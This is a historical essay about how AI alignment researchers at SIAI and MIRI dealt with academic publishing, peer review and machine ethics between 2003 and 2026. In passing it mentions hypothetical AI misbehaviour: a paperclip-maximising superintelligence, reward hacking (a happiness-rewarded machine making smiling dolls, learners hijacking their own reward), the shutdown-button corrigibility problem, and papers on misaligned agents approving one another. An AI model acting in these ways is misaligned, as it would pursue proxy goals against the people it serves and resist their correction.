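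Muehlhauser would have separated the two ideas, and for the second he cited Timothy Schroeder's 2004 work on how something desired as a means can come to be desired as an end. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was useful but left it out because the paper did not go into enough detail about building such an AI.

| Term in the 2004 paper | Term in a journal version | Literature to cite |
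|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Whichever existing name suited the paper, with a definition | Danielson; Allen and colleagues; other early work on the subject |
| Volition | Informed desire, or what a fully informed person would want | Sobel and the debate around his work |
| Extrapolation | One term for correcting a choice of means, another for changes in ends | Schroeder, on changes in ends |
| Spread | Uncertainty | |
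| Muddle | Inconsistency or incoherence | |

The last two changes are cosmetic, but the first three would have brought in other people's arguments along with their words. Philosophers had raised many objections to theories that define what is good for people by their idealized preferences, and the 2004 paper answered none of them. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, searched for the term after Muehlhauser mentioned it and found that some of the objections Dai had independently raised to Yudkowsky's theory were already standard in philosophy.

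The example also shows how much training matters, since Muehlhauser could do the rewriting because he had read a lot of philosophy and knew which terms to search for. A clever mathematician at SIAI who had never heard the phrase "informed desire" could not easily have looked it up. But Muehlhauser had learned this from reading, not from a philosophy doctorate, and he suggested that researchers who hated this kind of work could team up with someone who enjoyed it.

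### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that the 2004 paper needed rewriting, but not that it should be rewritten for philosophers. He asked whether publishing an idea in a philosophy journal, so that academics could discuss it "without losing face", would mean having to write a separate essay for anyone who wanted to understand it. He had opened Sobel's paper hoping for details that would help him work out what an extrapolated volition might be, but he stopped after a couple of pages and said he would not go on unless somebody produced a "human-readable version".

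He went further and suggested "just ignoring anything that was written for other philosophers". He cared about reaching the general public and competent researchers on artificial general intelligence. A philosopher with something to contribute could rewrite it in plain English. He made an exception for Bostrom, who he said wrote clearly.

That comment, by the alignment field's most influential writer, is the most direct evidence of deliberate neglect by alignment researchers. But it was about philosophy in general, and machine ethics was only partly philosophy. The Andersons' papers in AI magazines were not written for other philosophers in Yudkowsky's sense. Muehlhauser made a similar point when he replied that the AI researchers Yudkowsky wanted to reach read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*. Several commenters also defended philosophers' prose, and one was baffled that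 Yudkowsky dismissed it when he so often cited academic philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Derek Parfit.

Yudkowsky, SIAI's most prominent researcher, also said that only he and Carl Shulman could write such papers, and that he was busy with a book. He thought SIAI might get them from a junior researcher if it hired a professor as supervisor, but that this would not be easy either. It is hard to say whether this lack of available writers mattered more than his view that journal papers had little value, because people tend to think less of a task they have no time for.

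Muehlhauser soon published a short follow-up, *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, which listed four reasons he had heard from other people. Papers posted on websites seemed to get more attention and do more good than papers in journals. Journal papers took a lot of time, money and expertise. Authors had to get past reviewers' biases and journals' bias against new ideas. And it was easier to work with, and influence, established academics who had already gone through this process, as Shulman was doing.

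When a reader asked for a fuller argument, Muehlhauser said he probably wouldn't take the time to write one. Another reader pointed out that SIAI would still be publishing in journals if Shulman was a co-author. Muehlhauser replied that Shulman's name usually appeared only in the acknowledgements. Counting authors would therefore miss some of SIAI's influence on academic papers.

### Testing the arguments

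The debate resumed in June 2012, when Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, posted a list of reasons why academic papers were a terrible way to discuss ideas. She argued that papers were slow, that hardly anyone read them, that most people outside universities could not get them, and that academia rewarded conformity. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, replied point by point and said he no longer agreed with either of his 2011 posts. The 2011 and 2012 debates covered nearly every argument about academic publishing that alignment researchers have made since.

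According to one of the comments on Muehlhauser's follow-up, authors in several fields waited well over a year for publication, which is a long time in a new field. Readers did not have to wait that long, because the institute put most of its papers online when it finished them, and the journal or book version followed months later. FHI did the same with "Racing to the Precipice". Delay made journals a poor place for daily discussion, but it did not justify avoiding them altogether.

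The strongest objection to journals was the time and effort they required. Vance had just talked to a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a full year trying to get one piece of work published. Muehlhauser answered that academics put up with this because their careers depend on particular journals, and his staff's careers did not. He said his staff would take a paper elsewhere if a journal wanted 30 hours of revisions that didn't improve it. He admitted that Yudkowsky found it very difficult to write with proper references, and noted that "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" had none, although philosophers had discussed the same questions for centuries. Research assistants could do some of this work. One reader remarked that anyone who wrote a blog post to that standard might as well send it to a journal, since most of the work was already done.

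The evidence was mixed on whether journal publication brought more readers. One commenter had just read a doctoral thesis from Rutgers, which has a leading philosophy department, that named John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as its three inspirations. So a good philosophy student could find an unreviewed web document and take it seriously, though the commenter still wanted SIAI to publish in mainstream venues. Muehlhauser claimed that Bostrom's preprints did better than the journal versions, but this was weaker evidence because readers knew the preprints usually went on to appear in journals. A mathematician said colleagues were slightly more likely to look at a preprint that a good journal had accepted.

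Muehlhauser also named two people, Nick Beckstead and Jason Gaverick Matheny, who had come to the subject through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". He and Vance were both mostly counting people who might join their own community, so they would have counted a paper as a failure if every machine ethicist read it but none acted on it.

**Conformity.** Vance thought that academia limited what people could say and made them say it awkwardly. Muehlhauser replied that plenty of journals would probably accept the institute's kind of paper and that some already had. But he expected trouble with an article that he and Bostrom had written for *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. He thought the editors might find the article too philosophical, and it had no room to answer all the usual objections. If the magazine rejected it, he and Bostrom would publish it elsewhere.

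The 2011 complaints about bias and novelty are harder to assess because Muehlhauser's follow-up gave no example of a journal rejecting a paper for being too new. The complaints may have been correct, since Bill Hibbard's experience with the 2005 symposium suggests that organisers could be unreceptive to papers about superintelligent machines.

The best argument for journals was that they provided quality control and outside criticism. One commenter said that a pretty good paper usually became a really good one by the time its author had dealt with the reviewers' objections. Reviewers also stopped authors from misdescribing opponents or citing only the work that suited them, which a reader from another field could not easily check. Muehlhauser received both useful and useless comments from reviewers of two of his book chapters. He used the useful ones, ignored the rest, and thought both chapters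 had improved significantly. He contrasted academic papers with a long online debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, in which readers could interpret every other paragraph in five ways and had no references to check.

Defenders of online publication cited Grigori Perelman as a counterexample. He proved the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem, in preprints that he never sent to a journal. Another commenter wondered whether anyone would have noticed if Perelman had been "some guy" with no reputation. That question also applied to SIAI. Researchers can post work online without an editor's approval, but readers still choose what to open, often by the author's name. One LessWrong user later said that when they showed articles from the site to people in machine learning, some replied that they had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that.

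Muehlhauser's final position was a compromise. He thought Friendly AI research happened in conversation, and he had recently covered more in three hours with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and their colleague Anna Salamon than a 20-page paper could have held. He still saw value in papers, which attracted busy people who used peer review as a filter, saved the institute from explaining everything in person, gave it some credibility and forced its staff to write clearly. He noticed afterwards that he had not thought to list original research among the reasons for writing them.

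Too little of the conversation ended up in papers for this to be a sensible division of labour. A machine ethicist who read only the papers would have seen a small part of what alignment researchers were thinking about, and would have seen it late.

By 2018, the people building the AI Alignment Forum had chosen to publish and review research online. In a passage quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum entry (Pablo, 2022), they wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that they now expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. They wanted the forum to coordinate researchers with very different approaches, though only approaches within alignment.

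### Krueger's case for legible papers

In 2023 David Krueger, the machine learning researcher who had described how LessWrong put academics off, urged alignment researchers outside universities to write up their work so that other people could use it. He wanted "legible" results, which in practice meant papers with clearly stated claims in a form machine learning researchers recognised. By then alignment had its own funders and career programmes, so the problem was no longer a shortage of staff, as it had been at SIAI.

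Krueger asked alignment researchers why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they tended to answer that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy with things they would rather do.

None of the three is a complaint about reviewers. The second is about a narrow kind of training, since a person can have a doctorate in mathematics and still not know what a machine learning conference requires. The first is the most revealing, because researchers who think that everyone worth talking to is already a colleague will not notice what outsiders could have told them. Most computer scientists would have been among those outsiders, along with machine ethicists.

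Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that unpublished work gives its author a kind of moat, because newcomers have to come and ask about it and people with more skill can't easily make it obsolete. Readers objected that anyone could follow a link to a forum post, while many journal papers cost money. One thought that if people were fooling themselves, it was more likely because academic writing is boring and frustrating, which makes it tempting to exaggerate its drawbacks. Krueger replied that he was describing the effects of people's behaviour and did not necessarily mean that they wanted a moat, even subconsciously.

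Researchers also disagreed about how much research people give up to write papers. One researcher had worked on alignment full-time for two years, drawing on neuroscience, without writing a peer-reviewed paper, and had no plans to write one. This researcher estimated that for some projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would cut useful work by half or more, and said it could also distort the choice of what to study. The researcher also thought academics had bad habits, such as exaggerating how original a result was or splitting it into several papers. Good ideas would reach universities anyway, the researcher argued, through people like Krueger, who worked in both academia and the alignment community.

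This researcher also reached academics by reading their papers closely and writing to them. Some replied that perhaps nobody except their collaborators and the referees had ever read the paper in such detail. The researcher was confident that this correspondence had made the ideas known to far more neuroscientists than spending the same time publishing in neuroscience journals would have.

Another participant, who published both in journals and on the forums, thought this calculation left out most of the benefit. The author of a paper puts in nearly all the effort, but most of the benefit goes to others who can build on it. Researchers who consider only their own time will therefore publish too little, even if each calculates correctly. Without a referee to tell them, authors could also believe they were making progress when somebody else had already done the work. And people who never wrote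 a paper never learned how, which made each later paper look harder than it needed to be.

Both arguments are reasonable, and the better choice depends on the project. A half-formed idea that three colleagues are still changing every week should probably stay on a forum. A finished result needs an outside reader who can tell whether it duplicates existing work, because its author is badly placed to judge that. The researcher who wrote to neuroscientists had found such readers without journals, but supporters of journals answered that this took unusual energy and that a newcomer without a doctorate would struggle to get the same replies.

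Some participants recommended preprints as a compromise. Others warned that arXiv's moderators rejected papers that were plainly reformatted blog posts. One person who had turned two pieces of alignment work into preprints thought it was clearly worthwhile, but had first rewritten and expanded both substantially.

Since then the argument about speed has become stronger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they can't be "standing around writing". Alignment researchers in 2005 had much less reason to expect it that soon, so these remarks don't explain why they avoided the Arlington symposium or the journals that followed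 it. Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, said that machine learning researchers have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it opens. By the 2020s the alignment researchers' habit of posting first was normal in computer science, and the two fields differed more over whether authors submitted their papers for review afterwards than over delay.

### A journal for alignment research

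In 2026 a group of alignment researchers decided they needed a journal after all. Its managing editors are Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, and Jess Riedel. They think existing venues don't adequately serve theoretical and conceptual work that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve benchmark scores. MIRI's mathematical work of the 2010s would often have fitted that description.

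In their plans for the Alignment Journal, its editors criticized every existing option. They said that ordinary journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and that their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature. Reviewers at machine learning conferences are rushed and poorly motivated. Online forums are extremely fast, but only the most popular posts get deep expert attention. This last criticism matters because the editors used the forums and liked them. The Alignment Forum's founders had expected it to provide more comprehensive review than a journal could, but eight years later the editors thought that most work there was not getting such review.

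They propose to pay reviewers, at roughly $500 to $2,000 for each review. One possible scale works like this:

Payment = ($100 + $20 per page) × 2 if the review is excellent + $100 for each week before the four-week deadline + $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one finished two weeks early by a reviewer who also wrote the abstract would earn $1,500. The editors expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers and note that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They also warn that editors might favour friends, other academics might distrust the payments, and some government employees can't accept them.

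The reviewer abstract is the more original idea. One of the reviewers writes up to three paragraphs to help people decide whether to read the paper, covering its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier research. Reviews normally inform the decision to accept or reject a paper, but readers don't see them. Authors don't have to agree with the abstract, and they may withdraw the paper if they find the wording unacceptable and can't get it changed. The organisers tried this for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract. They had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers but saw very few. The first reviews came in promptly, but replies after the conference were slow.

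Such a summary could help a machine ethicist who cannot judge a paper's mathematics, or an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a philosophical argument is new. It would help only if the journal accepted papers that interested both groups.

The journal's organisers were hesitant about philosophy at first. When a reader asked if they would take very speculative philosophical work, they answered that publishing in fields with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight impression of softness could hurt it early on. They also said they needed a good editor in any field they covered. The reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory as one the journal ought to publish. Muehlhauser had said in 2011 that this paper was closer to the standard philosophical style than "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", but not quite there.

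The Alignment Journal's published scope is more welcoming. It now lists moral philosophy, including metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), among the subjects it especially wants to connect with alignment, and one of its eight senior editors, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher. But the journal is unlikely to review papers on the societal impacts, ethics and governance of AI, and every paper has to improve our understanding of AI systems. The editors want a theorem, a formal framework or an argument "precise enough to be wrong". A philosopher writing about how to combine many people's values might well meet that standard. The Andersons' program for the refusing patient would have been less likely to meet it, since it showed that a particular method worked in a small medical domain.

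Donors fund the journal, as they have usually funded alignment work. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with additional support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Authors must post a preprint before submitting, so the journal adds review to work that is already public. The organisers hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which would resolve most of Vance's complaint about delay.

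MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened to all authors in October 2026, after an invitation-only stage. Its website lists four papers under review. They cover the use of possibly misaligned AI agents to approve one another's actions, the danger of optimizing for an imperfect version of human values, whether capable agents must contain a model of the world, and the limits of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. None is about machine ethics. The four papers need nine reviewers in total and have three so far.

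## When alignment work went before academic organisers and reviewers

Academic organisers, editors and referees judged alignment work on several occasions between 2003 and 2018. Those who accepted some of it included central figures in machine ethics. The known cases are too few to give an acceptance rate, and they aren't a random sample, because most refusals stay confidential. Referees' surviving written reasons at least show what those particular academics objected to. Machine ethicists accepted several alignment papers for their own publications but then made little visible use of them.

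### Bostrom's paperclip paper

Nick Bostrom's "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" came out in 2003, in the second volume of proceedings from the Baden-Baden workshop. Smit and Wallach were among the volume's editors, so two of the first organisers of machine ethics helped publish one of the earliest academic papers on alignment. Selection for a small workshop volume is usually light, and Bostrom was also a participant, so his paper was easier to publish than a stranger's would have been.

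Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Such a machine might reason about ethics better than people do, but that would not by itself give it good goals. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose main goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, without malfunctioning or bearing anyone ill will. He thought a machine with a truly friendly main goal would want to keep it, so the designers' most important task was to choose the right goal at the start.

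Machine ethicists could have taken this up, since they were also deciding what values to give a machine. But in 2006 Allen, Smit and Wallach, who had all been at the workshops, told readers that they were not futurists. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher who had written for the 2005 symposium, sketched the field's history in 2013 and mentioned Bostrom only as a participant in the workshop. The philosopher Susan Schneider did reprint Bostrom's paper in 2009, but in an anthology called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, which probably didn't help with colleagues who already dismissed machine ethics as science fiction.

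A difference in aims probably explains this neglect better than peer review or low standing does, as with Bostrom's later work. The paper was a warning and contained no method that the Andersons could have programmed.

### Hibbard's rejected paper

The organisers of the 2005 AAAI symposium on machine ethics refused a paper about superintelligent machines by Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Hibbard had publicly criticised SIAI's theory and had contributed to an AAAI symposium the year before. The refusal is therefore only indirect evidence of how the organisers would have treated SIAI, and it is not an example of academics turning away somebody without a university post.

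Hibbard (2005) based *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* on the premise that ethics rests on a social contract. The contract has moved towards equality, partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. Machines far more intelligent than people would end that rough equality. They could do every job better and more cheaply, leaving everyone unemployed at a time when there was enough wealth for all. A person can know only about 200 people well, but these machines could know everybody in the world well, which would give them great power over politics.

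Designers can choose a machine's motives, unlike those of a human being. Hibbard wanted machines to learn by reinforcement, repeating whatever earns a reward, and wanted the reward to be the long-term happiness of all humans, with priority for the least happy. He thought the stakes were so high that the choice of motives had to be political, and the paper called for a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines.

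Hibbard also answered an objection from online discussions, that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness might fill the world with smiling dolls. Hibbard argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise people and their happiness better than we do. This is not a good answer, because a machine can know that a doll isn't happy and still make dolls if its reward counts them. But the problem is the same kind as the one in the coin-collecting game, and Hibbard had presented it to machine ethics reviewers in 2005.

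One of those reviewers did not mention it. Hibbard posted this reviewer's comments, with replies, as *Comments 1 rebuttal*. The reviewer thought that the background sections squeezed in too much and contained many errors, and that the rest made too many false or questionable claims, such as that intelligence is the ultimate source of power in the world and that political processes must settle machine values. The reviewer objected to the second claim because few ethicists would settle a moral dispute by a vote. The reviewer also asked why intelligent machines would value everyone's happiness.

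Hibbard replied that this last point was a requirement for designers, not a prediction. That was the paper's general argument, but Hibbard did write in one sentence that the machines "will value everyone's happiness", so the reviewer's reading was understandable. Hibbard also complained that the reviewer had given no example of an error in the background sections. There is at least one, since the ethics section at one point attributes John Rawls's theory of justice to another philosopher, R. M. Hare. Hibbard had the stronger argument on the political point, because American gun control, which the reviewer had brought up, is an ethical dispute that politics settles.

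The reviewer did not object to Hibbard's employer or say that superintelligence was too speculative for the symposium. Instead, the reviewer checked the paper claim by claim, as philosophers learn to do, and the paper covered Aristotle, Hobbes, Marx, Rawls and neuroscience in a few pages. That fits the explanation based on training better than the one based on standing. But these are one reviewer's comments, and the organisers may have had other reasons. They offered Hibbard a poster and a short abstract, so they were willing to include the subject in some form.

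Hibbard later criticised the symposium's programme as well. According to the *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, every paper about implementing machine ethics relied on logic except Guarini's, which used a neural network. This was an exaggeration, since Cloos's household robot worked with probabilities and AAAI lists a paper called "What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?". Hibbard was more justified in saying that the symposium should have considered reinforcement learning, which alignment researchers at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind used heavily ten years later.

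A more serious complaint was that the organisers had rejected at least two papers on the practical dangers of intelligent machines, Hibbard's own and one by "a well-known writer on AI ethics". They had accepted Selmer Bringsjord's paper, which discussed such dangers only to argue against them. If this is right, the organisers may have been more willing to publish doubts about superintelligence than warnings about it. But nobody outside the committee knows how many other papers they rejected or what those papers were about.

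Machine ethicists had turned down Hibbard, a university scientist, and do not seem to have taken up the paper, which he posted on a university web page. Alignment researchers did read his work, at first mostly to disagree. In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used a 2001 article by Hibbard as an example of technical failure. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning in general with one particular kind of neural network. A few years later, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* set reinforcement learners aside because they might hijack their own reward. It proposed considering machines that value states of the world directly, and cited a newer paper by Hibbard for that approach. Muehlhauser, as head of SIAI, also published a long conversation with Hibbard, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*.

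### SIAI at computing and philosophy conferences

SIAI's own researchers did better than Hibbard with academic organisers. In October 2009 Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton had two papers at the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference in Tokyo. Both papers addressed machine ethicists directly and used their vocabulary.

"Machine Ethics and Superintelligence" argued that machine ethicists usually assumed that machines would be less capable than people and that designers would improve them step by step in a society humans still ran. These assumptions suited the near future and made the problem much easier, but they might not hold for machines at least as capable as people. "Which Consequentialism?" took up a suggestion from Wallach, Allen and Smit that a moral machine might judge actions by their outcomes. Philosophers have many versions of this theory. For example, maximising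 total happiness can favour a very different population from maximising average happiness. The paper concluded that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements.

SIAI researchers and their associates also spoke at the European conference in the same series, in 2009 and 2010. In "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" (2010), Joshua Fox and Shulman argued that nobody should count on more intelligent machines to behave better, even though humans have tended to become more cooperative as they learned more.

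The organisers of such conferences choose talks mainly from abstracts, and each of the Tokyo papers takes up three pages in the proceedings. This was a much lighter test than journal review. Still, the organisers accepted authors who worked for or with a charity that had no university tie, as the AAAI organisers had accepted Cloos. Like Cloos, these authors had read the machine ethics literature and replied to it.

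Machine ethicists seem to have paid very little attention to these papers. Guarini's 2013 history does not mention them, although they covered the same subject. That is weak evidence of indifference, since few people look for three-page papers in conference proceedings. SIAI did not follow them up with journal articles, which Muehlhauser complained about in 2011.

### The 2013 issue of *Topoi*

Fox had more success with another co-author, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Their "Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence" was the opening article in the philosophy journal *Topoi*'s 2013 issue on machine ethics. Guarini wrote the introduction. Of the other four papers, three were by people who had contributed to the 2005 symposium: Thomas Powers, Guarini, and Paul Bello with Selmer Bringsjord. In the remaining paper, Gregory Reed and Nicholas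 Jones asked whether one could construct a measure of evil to help with military decisions.

Yampolskiy and Fox criticised much of machine ethicists' work. They thought it a mistake to treat intelligent machines as moral agents, which can act rightly or wrongly, or as moral patients, which others can wrong. They also doubted that rules restricting a machine's behaviour would keep it safe. Instead they wanted engineers to build systems with human-friendly values and to prove that the systems would keep those values even while redesigning themselves. This proposal was close to SIAI's programme, and their paper opened a journal issue on machine ethics.

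Guarini's introduction summarised the article respectfully but placed its subject partly outside machine ethics. Guarini divided the field into a practical approach, which aims to build machines for some use, and a reflexive one, which uses machines to understand ethics better. Guarini wrote that the question of whether to build extremely intelligent machines, and which ones, was "not generally seen as part of machine ethics". It belonged to the ethics of building intelligent machines, which Susan Anderson treated as a branch of machine metaethics. Guarini still saw a connection, because people who build a machine that can make other machines have to decide which ones it may make.

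This case shows that a machine ethicist could accept an alignment paper, place it first in an issue, and still tell readers that its main question belonged to a neighbouring subject. The effect on readers may have been much the same as if the paper had appeared elsewhere. Powers's article, the next in the issue, suggested that some computers might be moral agents without being moral patients, which Yampolskiy and Fox denied. Nothing in Guarini's summaries suggests that either article responded to the other.

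The issue is harder to use as evidence about standing. Guarini did not explain how the papers were chosen, so the authors may have answered an open call or been invited. Yampolskiy's university post may have helped, which would fit Muehlhauser's advice about established co-authors. But Fox had already spoken at an academic conference with Shulman, who had no university post.

By the mid-2010s, academic workshops on ethics were regularly accepting alignment papers. "Corrigibility", the 2015 paper about the shutdown button, appeared at an AAAI workshop on AI and ethics. Nate Soares wrote "The Value Learning Problem" as a technical report in January 2015 and revised it for a 2016 ethics workshop at IJCAI, another large AI conference, according to MIRI's record of its publications. MIRI's staff wrote all of the second paper and much of the first, so working for a charity did not keep them out.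 However, these workshops covered AI ethics in general, and most attendees did not work on artificial moral agents.

### A referee explains a rejection

Philosophy journals were harder to get into. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares and published much of the report on a personal blog, in a post titled *On Functional Decision Theory* that had reader comments by January 2019. Referees' reports are normally confidential, but Schwarz made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside universities and Schwarz wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining a following among philosophers.

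The paper defended functional decision theory, a new theory of rational choice that MIRI had developed in its work on how an AI should make decisions. Suppose somebody can pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. Causal decision theory, the most popular account among philosophers, compares the consequences of the available actions and recommends paying. Functional decision theory instead compares what would happen if the theory itself recommended paying or refusing. It recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thought this advice insane for someone already facing blackmail, but he didn't consider that a reason to reject the paper, since referees often recommend papers that don't convince them.

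In the report, Schwarz criticised how Yudkowsky and Soares made their case. Different parts of the paper described the theory in incompatible ways. The theory requires a person to imagine that a mathematical function gives a different answer from the one it does, but the paper did not explain how to reason from such an impossible assumption. It also did not mention two similar theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, and it ignored most of the detailed versions of the theory it was attacking. Schwarz still thought the paper made a significant point and recommended letting them resubmit it after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through one round of revisions.

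Schwarz denied that the authors' position as outsiders affected the result, and pointed out that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. Referees are not the best judges of their own biases, but anybody can check these criticisms against the paper. Most of the criticisms concern what philosophers learn in graduate school, such as how to state a theory precisely and whose work to discuss. They also closely resemble the changes Muehlhauser had recommended for "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" seven years earlier.

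Soares had more success with Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher. Their paper on the same theory appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals. Philosophers were willing to publish the theory once someone with their training had helped to present it. Levinstein also had a university post, so the effects of training and standing are as hard to separate here as in Bostrom's case.

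*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* says that many people in the community around LessWrong took the theory very seriously, but that academic decision theorists did not and had discussed it very little in public. It gives Schwarz's post as the one exception. The known rejection therefore led to the most detailed academic response that the theory had received until then.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI in 2016

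The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research came from a funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's work unusually hard to judge, so they asked other people to review it.

Unlike journal reviewers, these reviewers were helping a funder decide how much money MIRI should get. Some had to say whether the research would make AI safer, which a journal editor would seldom ask. The reviewers also knew whose work they were reading. None was reviewing as a machine ethicist, so their opinions are evidence about computer science, not machine ethics. But they gave their reasons at length, and Open Philanthropy published many of their reports with the names removed.

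The review covered five results from the previous 18 months, all on what MIRI called highly reliable agent design. One was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. For example, a program might install a new version of itself only after proving that version safe. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a logical system can prove about its own reliability. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had found a partial way around this limit and implemented it in an existing proof-checking program.

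The other four were about logical uncertainty. Nobody knows the 10^100th digit of pi. In ordinary probability theory, the probability that it is a 7 must be 0 or 1, because mathematics already settles the answer, but a sensible gambler who can't do the calculation would say 1 in 10. MIRI wanted a theory that would also give 1 in 10. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for assigning such probabilities consistently with the logical links between statements. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" was about learning from patterns in the results of earlier calculations when later results take longer and longer to arrive. Vadim Kosoy's "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft on a similar subject, and the fifth result, "logical induction", was still confidential.

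Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as external reviewers of MIRI's work. It asked them how new, difficult and well argued the results were, how clearly the papers were written, and whether the work improved understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, also judged whether the work would help with AI risk. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, and the staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

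Before the reviews began, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had estimated how likely an external reviewer was to call each paper good.

| Result | Status at the time | Soares's estimate for "good" | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein and Kumar on self-reference | In the proceedings of a 2015 conference on theorem proving | 10% | Impressive and very well written |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Unpublished draft | 25% | Very mixed |
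| "Inductive Coherence" | Preprint | 20% | Sound but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | Preprint | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, and little that was new |
| "Logical induction" | Not yet written up | No estimate | Only Dewey and Christiano saw it |

The reports in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) are detailed and mostly courteous. The external reviewer of Fallenstein and Kumar's paper guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

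Reviewers were much less enthusiastic about the preprints. One complained that the algorithm in "Inductive Coherence" would be hopelessly slow, that the paper didn't discuss this, and that it wasn't clear why anyone should want the particular properties the algorithm guaranteed. This reviewer had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and called the authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". A reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" found mistakes in the main proof, probably fixable, and listed research on delayed feedback that the authors had missed or misdescribed. That reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, while another thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

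Open Philanthropy concluded that the work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive, apart from Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. It compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving these problems would be crucial for making AI safe, and they agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of relevance especially tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about such questions for longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers.

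The reviewers summarised the papers carefully, so they probably had not dismissed MIRI because of its reputation. The researchers' training better explains how the papers were received. The paper the reviewers liked best belonged to an established specialism in which Kumar had worked on earlier projects. "Asymptotic Convergence" was in a specialism that none of its authors came from, and its reviewers noticed the unusual notation and missing references. Open Philanthropy believed that reputation did matter elsewhere, because MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to be associated with it.

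Open Philanthropy eventually gave MIRI $500,000, partly because of MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem, the chance that the reviewers were wrong, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

### MIRI's reply and the 2017 grant

Soares (2016) accepted much of this criticism in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling alone, and described one of the harshest reports as "quite good". He conceded that the disputed proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. MIRI was interested in how hard it turned out to be to combine the obvious way of respecting logical links with the obvious way of learning from patterns. Soares had counted the two papers as one result, but the reviewers judged them separately.

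Soares also defended MIRI's choice of problems, saying that it looked for questions that suited no existing field because other researchers would already be working on the rest. Such questions were often "an awkward fit for academia", which was partly why an independent institute was needed. Even before the reviews came in, Yudkowsky expected the most useful ideas to look so simple that a reviewer would think anybody could have had them, and he regarded difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. This may be true of some important ideas, but it would make almost any review useless as a test, because MIRI could be on the right track whether its results were easy or hard.

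The forecasts by Soares, MIRI's director, are more helpful because he made them in advance. He correctly expected a lukewarm reception from academics, but he did not predict which paper they would admire. He gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10% chance of a good report from outside, lower than two of the three others, and said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws.

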